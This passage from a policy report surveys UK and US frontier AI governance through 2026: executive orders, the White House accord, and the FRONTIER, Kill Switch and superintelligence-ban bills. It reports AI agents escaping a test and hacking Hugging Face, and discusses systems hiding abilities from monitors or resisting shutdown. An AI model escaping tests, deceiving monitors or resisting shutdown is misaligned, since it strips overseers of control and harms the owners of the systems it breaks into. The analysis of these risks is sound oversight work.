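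The government replied late to the Joint Committee. It didn't commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the institute, and said it would keep the existing framework under review (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*).

### The clause in the cyber bill

Ministers have sought one narrower power, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that they tabled on 19 October 2026. The amendment would help the government understand how AI causes cyber incidents, and ministers would set the details in later regulations after consulting the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

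Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith thinks it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for instance, a British energy company relied on its model. She also complains that the government introduced the power too late for Parliament to examine it properly. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, finds the clause too weak. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says reporting near misses would be voluntary. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules.

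Both could turn out to be right, because so much depends on regulations that ministers haven't written. When the Commons debated the bill in late November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Burnham's warning

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. AI at first seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although it remained highly uncertain whether systems could ever build better versions of themselves without human help (Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*). The next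 day Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was "at the tipping point". He also disclosed that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions.

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI benefits the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors. The statement includes a promise to pass the cyber bill but doesn't mention a frontier AI bill. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws."

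The second and third guardrails closely match gaps that the Commons committee had found in British safeguards twelve days earlier. Burnham was therefore asking other governments to support duties that his own hadn't imposed. He can reply that the main developers are American and Chinese, so rules that both countries accept would achieve more than a British law. But a G20 compact, unlike a British bill, needs the agreement of President Trump, who has rejected international regulation.

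The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027. If the next King's Speech does not come before late 2027, Burnham may have to ask them to sign the compact before Parliament has seen a British bill.

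## The White House, 2023–2026

Burnham's compact will need support from a White House whose policy on frontier AI has changed sharply since 2023. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and in 2026 his officials disagreed over whether the government should examine new models before release.

### Biden's reporting rule

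Biden signed his order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but one of these required the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models report to the government. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

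Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that later bills adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This partly met the objection Newsom later made to California's bill, that a small specialised model can be as dangerous as a large one. The dangers the order used to define the models it covered also included the ability to evade human control through deception, so the order addressed loss of control as well as misuse.

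Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to collect information from companies without waiting for Congress. But the order gave no official the power to approve models, so a developer could report an alarming test result and still release the model. Because the reporting rule depended on an executive order, the next president could end it without a vote.

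### Why Trump revoked it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the administration's reasons, calling Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and his approach to regulation "top-down". Those are strong words for a rule that required reports but not permission. The objection makes more sense as a prediction about later rules, because a government that knows about every large training run can more easily restrict them.

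The new aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI. In the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the AI Action Plan released that July, Trump calls maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three accompanying orders, which sped up data center construction, promoted exports of American AI, and required agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy and ideological neutrality. Trump later issued an order against state AI laws and, in March 2026, a framework for federal legislation.

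The plan also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Companies would take part voluntarily.

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology firms. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported that the abilities of the latest models had "spooked" leaders across the government.

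Mythos turned the cyber risk from a future concern into a present one for officials. An American company had built the model and was declining to sell it. Hospitals, banks and water companies run software with undiscovered flaws, and an attacker with such a model might find them faster than the owners can repair them.

Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for testing future AI models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, so his remark sounded like a proposal to license AI models. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, quickly played it down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

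Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, expected Chinese and other foreign models to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, whatever American companies did. He wanted the government to strengthen its computer systems in the meantime. If he was right, reviewing only American models would delay the threat by a few months at most. But a review could also let officials and software companies use the unreleased model to find and fix flaws during those months. His argument also applies less well to biological weapons, against which there is no equivalent of a software update.

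Trump's upcoming trip to Beijing and a disagreement among officials also slowed a decision in May. One industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome of the trip. The officials disagreed over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should do the testing.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. BGR writes that the draft would have let companies give the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The Next Web described the 90-day testing as mandatory, but BGR's account is more detailed and calls the access voluntary.

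### What Trump ordered in June

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in private on 2 June. The part on frontier models works in three steps.

First, agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret systems, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Second, a developer may ask the government whether its model is covered and may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Third, the developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of essential systems can find weaknesses in those systems early.

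A company can decline any of this without penalty, and the order has no provision for delaying a release because of a test result. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so agencies can't use the section to require a licence, though Congress could still pass a law requiring one.

Other parts follow Sacks's approach more closely. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and distribute fixes, and federal agencies had to strengthen their own systems within 30 days.

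Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document. Cooksey said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publicly called the order an important step.

Trump's order differs from Biden's policy more than PPC Land suggested when it called the order "a full circle" back to that policy. Biden required companies to send the government information but didn't give it access to their models. Trump's order provides for access, but companies don't have to take part. Biden's rule also covered several dangers, including loss of control, whereas Trump's wouldn't cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen unless the model was also good at hacking.

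The administration was willing to be much stricter outside this framework. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Gold on the disputes in Washington, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials thought users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the action was overblown and had no technical basis. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Both disputes were eventually settled, and the companies released the models widely.

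The administration had ruled out licensing, yet it kept an Anthropic model off the market for a time. This suggests that some officials who opposed a permanent review accepted that the government might have to stop a particular release. Under a licensing law, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what standard the model had to meet and how to appeal.

Anthropic had a separate dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026, when it would not remove safeguards that kept its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court later ruled against the designation. Anthropic worked closely with the White House throughout.

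### CAISI and the NSA

On 5 May, while officials were still arguing over the draft, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now test models from most of the leading American developers. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Axios' source said staff received no explanation. Gold's sources later said the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with the planned executive order.

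According to Gold, CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies. It has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, far less than the British institute. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised its lack of a permanent director in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI gets access to companies' models through voluntary agreements and cannot demand it.

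The June order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA's director makes the decision, and the Commerce Department's standards agency, which includes CAISI, is only consulted. BGR noticed that one late change favoured the department by adding the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to be consulted.

Some officials wanted the NSA to take over testing, while others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. Other suggestions were to move CAISI to another department or into the White House.

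The NSA is the more obvious choice if the main danger is hacking. It knows how foreign governments break into computers, and some of that knowledge is classified. But a company's engineers can't easily correct a flaw if the test that revealed it is secret, and outside researchers can't check whether the test was any good. A civilian agency such as CAISI could publish its methods, and chemists and biologists without security clearance could help write them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called CAISI essential for finding out whether models know classified information and might leak it. This is a good argument for government testing, but it could also support giving the job to the NSA.

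People familiar with the matter told Gold that even after the order, companies weren't sure which models the government would review. The administration responded that it was still working with industry on the framework.

### The July attack and official concern

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The administration's framework didn't fit this incident. Its June order offered officials a look at a finished model shortly before release, but OpenAI's agents had caused harm during testing. The order also told the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody had directed this attack. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents.

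Concern about AI rose quickly in Washington. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told CNN that "nobody" in Congress had treated AI regulation as an immediate priority six months earlier, but that a growing number now found it urgent. Carson leads a political committee that supports AI safety, so he has an interest in saying this. Paul Christiano, a former senior technical adviser at CAISI, estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of controlling AI would fail before it became broadly superhuman.

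Trump still opposed new regulation and chose instead to ask AI companies for a promise. According to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, he cited competition from Chinese companies and said federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a meeting at the White House. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The table is based on the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

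| Clause | What each company promises | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure they don't hack "in unintended ways" | How good the controls must be, and what happens to a model that fails |
| Internal team | To give a team the authority to check that the controls work and problems are fixed | Whether the team can stop a release |
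| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Who may audit, how often and by what method |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the system and receive reports from staff and auditors | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The first clause usefully goes further than the June order by covering training. In Europe, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to what a company's models do before they go on sale. Under the clause, a signatory whose agents escape a test has clearly broken its promise.

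Under the accord, an auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to catch 60% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and it catches 60%, the filter is working as intended even though 40% of the requests get through. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would instead have to judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

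The two internal clauses depend on executives listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is the best evidence against relying on internal controls alone. A board committee that hears directly from staff could help if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

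### Whether self-policing can work

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no mechanism to enforce it. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

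The administration bases its case partly on the expertise needed to understand frontier models, which Trump said are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into." Companies can also change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite a rule, and a voluntary promise is less likely than a rule to slow them down while China catches up. Trump pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI.

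The point about expertise is true, but California's expert group had treated it as a reason for outside checks. Policing is also a better answer to misuse than to loss of control, because the FBI can arrest a criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank, but when an agent acts against its operator's wishes, there is no criminal to arrest.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes a better case. It argues that public promises may have legal consequences because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company that breaks them. Companies can also choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and courts could later use the audits to tell an accident from negligence.

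But Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise that vague. The FTC would have an easy case against a company that never appointed an auditor, but not against one that hired a lenient auditor. New developers that haven't signed the accord have made no promises. Cato also worries about the government, because the accord sets no limit on what officials may do to a company they think has broken its promises. Officials had already used export controls against Anthropic.

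Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach altogether, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord does nothing about that race, and Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the same day OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent.

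The signatories disagreed with Trump's circle about what they had signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim that the work was finished.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, according to *Trump’s AI power move* in Eastern Eye. The force reports to Trump and Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the government's work on AI, and it has no stated power to test models or issue rules.

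The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Under its charter, it is to address threats while preventing overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Before the appointment, Clayton had opposed a pause, because other countries would continue, and had said that existing laws on consumer protection and product liability could deal with harm from AI. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may test how far existing law reaches. According to Duball, it accuses the company of breaking California's computer fraud law, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, citing the state's SB 53, argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

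He also compared AI to aviation, where the United States had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison supports a stricter policy than his. American regulators must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and an independent federal board investigates crashes. The June order rules out a certification requirement for AI, at least under its own authority, and the accord provides for no similar board.

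The most visible step since October came from the Justice Department, which announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities, serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's force, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The founding memorandum mainly addresses misuse by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It also refers to "other unlawful conduct" by companies, which might cover a developer whose agents break into someone else's systems, but prosecutors would first have to decide that the developer had committed a crime.

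## The US Congress, 2025–2026: state laws and rival federal bills

The president's task forces can recommend federal AI laws, but only Congress can pass them. For much of 2025 and 2026 its members argued over whether to stop the states from regulating AI, although they hadn't agreed on federal rules to replace the state ones. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a law putting safety duties on frontier developers.

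### The attempt to stop state laws

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt by setting a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a dangerous incident. New York could still demand a report within 24 hours if the rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

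The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have suspended state AI laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. The 99 included Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed, so the vote doesn't show how many senators wanted the states to regulate AI.

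Supporters of preemption tried again that December, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state's law, so in the order he directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

The order also promised a framework for a federal law that would preempt state laws, and the White House published one in March 2026. In it, the administration asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of these aims deals with catastrophic risk. A preemptive law limited to them could have displaced California's and New York's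 frontier safety laws without a federal replacement.

### How much of a patchwork there is

The administration's main argument for preemption is that companies can't cope with a "patchwork" of state laws. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the states were going "in fifty different directions" and pointed to the 1,200 AI bills state legislators had introduced in 2026.

Most state AI bills never become law. State legislators introduced 1,136 in 2025 and enacted 136, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden's (2026) memo for the Institute for Family Studies. Hayden also examined 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them (12%), from just 12 states, placed specific rules on companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the others fund AI, such as a North Carolina law that provides $3.5 million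 for university research.

The institute, which promotes marriage and family life, has reason to defend the states because some of their laws protect children from chatbots. But it doesn't reject preemption altogether. Hayden prefers a federal floor, as in a proposal by Blackburn that would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

His count is good evidence that the figure of 1,200 exaggerates the problem, but weaker evidence for his claim that state laws reflect a "growing consensus" about how Americans want to govern AI. He bases this claim on concerns the laws share, such as safety and transparency, but two states that both want transparency can still require different documents. The number of laws is also a poor measure of their cost, since one large state can affect the whole industry. In WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, Adam Kovacevich, who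 leads the industry group Chamber of Progress, complained of "a creep of blue state laws" that amounts to a national standard.

Colorado is a better example for the administration. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems, but its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, worried that the law would hold back new technology and said he would prefer a federal framework. Legislators tried and failed to rework the law in 2025, so they postponed it until June 2026.

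Frontier developers face a small patchwork of state laws. The sponsors of the main federal bill name only three state frontier safety measures they want to override, from California, New York and Illinois.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bargain

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to trade preemption of state laws for safety rules. Companies would follow one national standard instead of several state ones, and in return the largest would have to publish safety plans and accept outside audits.

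The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026, would have given CAISI, the government's small testing centre, a basis in law. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, more than six times the centre's existing budget. CAISI would also have licensed the auditors.

One clause in the draft would have barred every government from regulating companies with information they had given CAISI, which might have made companies franker. But CAISI was also supposed to refer problems found in the audits to the Attorney General, and the draft doesn't explain how it could do that without using what the companies had provided.

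The bipartisan draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have enforced laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would displace the frontier safety laws and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

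Brad Carson, the former congressman who supports AI safety, said the draft turned the existing floor into a "federal ceiling". The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption clause. On the day of the release, a group of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent. But according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), he complained that she hadn't first won over enough members and organisations.

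The concession on state laws didn't win over Republican leaders either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. The White House was sceptical of any plan with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

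On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a shorter bill that kept the safety rules but narrowed the preemption. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could keep laws that protect children or regulate how companies use AI, and California's law on training data would probably survive too. But the preemption might last longer than the three years in the draft, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no end date.

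Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish information about each new model at release. A developer would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million. These financial thresholds would cover a well-funded laboratory with modest sales, which California's revenue test can leave out.

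The act is also clearer than California's law about a case like the Hugging Face attack. Any "loss of control" of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in the June draft. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack, although the act doesn't define loss of control.

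The table compares these two texts with the main rival proposals. Details of the "kill switch" bill come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and details of the proposed ban come from Sanders and Casar's summary.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $50M in yearly revenue; safety frameworks only above $500M | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; undergo audits | CAISI and attorneys general | $1M per violation per day | Blocks laws on developing AI models for three years |
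| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in tiers by revenue and AI spending | The same, with 72 hours to report; continuous assessment of the largest developers | A new under secretary of commerce and attorneys general | $1M per violation per day; $10M for breaching an emergency order | Blocks state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
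| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Companies that earn at least $500M a year from AI systems that took over $100M of computing power to develop | Be able to restrict or shut down the system; report incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2M a day; $20M for breaching a shutdown order | None, except that state open-records laws wouldn't apply to companies' submissions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Anyone who develops advanced AI | Stop until a new agency has set rules; never build superintelligence | The new agency | 20 years in prison; dissolution of a company | The summary doesn't mention it |

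### Shutting a system down

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop its system from running, cut off users and shut the whole system down. In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

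*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". But some incidents need no victims, such as a system hiding its abilities from a monitor or interfering with an instruction to shut down.

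The act may not cover the attack that made it look urgent. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the act's definition of red-teaming requires. But the act doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applies.

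Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk without waiting for an incident. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. According to Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

That rule might have helped Anthropic in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos off the market. It could also conflict with Lieu's bill. If a model began to disable its own off switch, both secretaries might claim authority over it, or Homeland Security might no longer be able to act.

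### A ban and several more proposals

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further with a bill they announced on 3 September and introduced in both houses later that month. It would impose a pause until a new agency was working and had rules for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their development, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

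Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a more concrete definition of superintelligence than the one in the sponsors' summary. The criteria include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep operating when a person tries to turn the system off. OpenAI's models entered secured systems without permission in July, so whether they already fit the definition may depend on whether a system has to meet one criterion or several.

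Ro Khanna co-sponsored the ban, although in 2024 he had opposed California's much milder safety bill. He also plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, until federal safeguards were in place.

Other legislators have proposed smaller measures. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would let people sue developers and operators when AI agents hack into computer systems, and Trahan has a similar bill. In November the California Democrat Sara Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another proposal.

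### September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and made the same promise for OpenAI.

Amodei's essay and other warnings from the industry changed the mood in Congress. But WYSO reported that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election, and that their leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, told the companies to regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the country would "lose our edge to China". Hakeem Jeffries, the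 Democratic leader in the House, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", in line with what leading AI figures were saying about slowing down.

Johnson's advice is hard to follow for a company that expects its rivals to keep going, and Amodei had asked for coordination as well as self-restraint. The argument about China is also much stronger against a pause than against audits or incident reports, which might cost a developer some money and take time but would let it continue. Jeffries didn't say what the action should be, so a vote for either the FRONTIER Act or Sanders's ban would have been consistent with his call for action.

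The parties were also divided internally. Scalise favoured broad preemption, and Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, doubted that companies could survive under 50 different sets of rules. But Republicans who valued states' rights opposed preemption, and Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said that Texas, Florida and Utah had been "leading the charge" to hold technology companies accountable. Nathaniel Moran wanted a federal power to shut AI systems down. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, called for restrictions on AI at the same event as Sanders, and that the two were already united in opposing data centers.

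Among Democrats, Trahan wanted a bill that Republicans could support, and Sanders wanted a ban. Lieu's group was preparing a plan for 2027, when it expected to be in the majority. That gave Democrats a reason to wait until January rather than agree to a compromise in September, which would have needed Johnson's approval.

Some of the alliances crossed party lines. In June Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, with voting shares it could use to block harmful decisions. That week Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies, but he was thinking of sharing the profits with the public, which wouldn't require a say over safety.

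Nix (2026) reports in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that by 25 September lawmakers were finding "little agreement on what action to take".

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jeffries is due to become Speaker in January 2027, and Democrats will decide which bills the committees consider.

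In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter with a rising electricity bill and a voter who fears that AI will escape human control could give the same answer, though only the second cares much about safety audits. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, and an AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

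The election also brought in new members with their own plans for AI. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat, wants federal safety standards with independent checks and fines. He may have to vote on whether to preempt SB 53, the law he wrote in California. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause in AI development.

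Trump is still president after the election and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A bill that Trump would sign would be much easier to pass, but he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

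Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. He added that they might struggle to persuade voters that such a law dealt with all their concerns. The framework would help Democrats pass protections for children, but it offers much less to a member who wants audits of frontier models.

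The states may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass new AI laws, companies will have a stronger case for a single federal standard, and more Democrats will have their own states' laws to defend.

### The dispute over a new committee

Congress hasn't decided who should write an AI law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

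One proposal is a new congressional committee for AI. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a special panel in the House, but by November some Democrats due to lead existing committees were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

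A new committee could employ specialists and settle conflicts between bills, such as the two proposals for emergency orders. But it would help only if it could send bills to the floor itself. Schumer's own AI forums of 2023 lacked that power, so they ended with a request that the existing committees do the work. The committee leaders who object have a personal interest, but they can fairly argue that a new panel would need months to hire staff and hold hearings.

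House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides. It has more than two dozen members, who intend to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out quickly what went wrong after an AI incident. The caucus is a voluntary group, so it can draft bills but can't move them through Congress.

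### Why chip controls found a route

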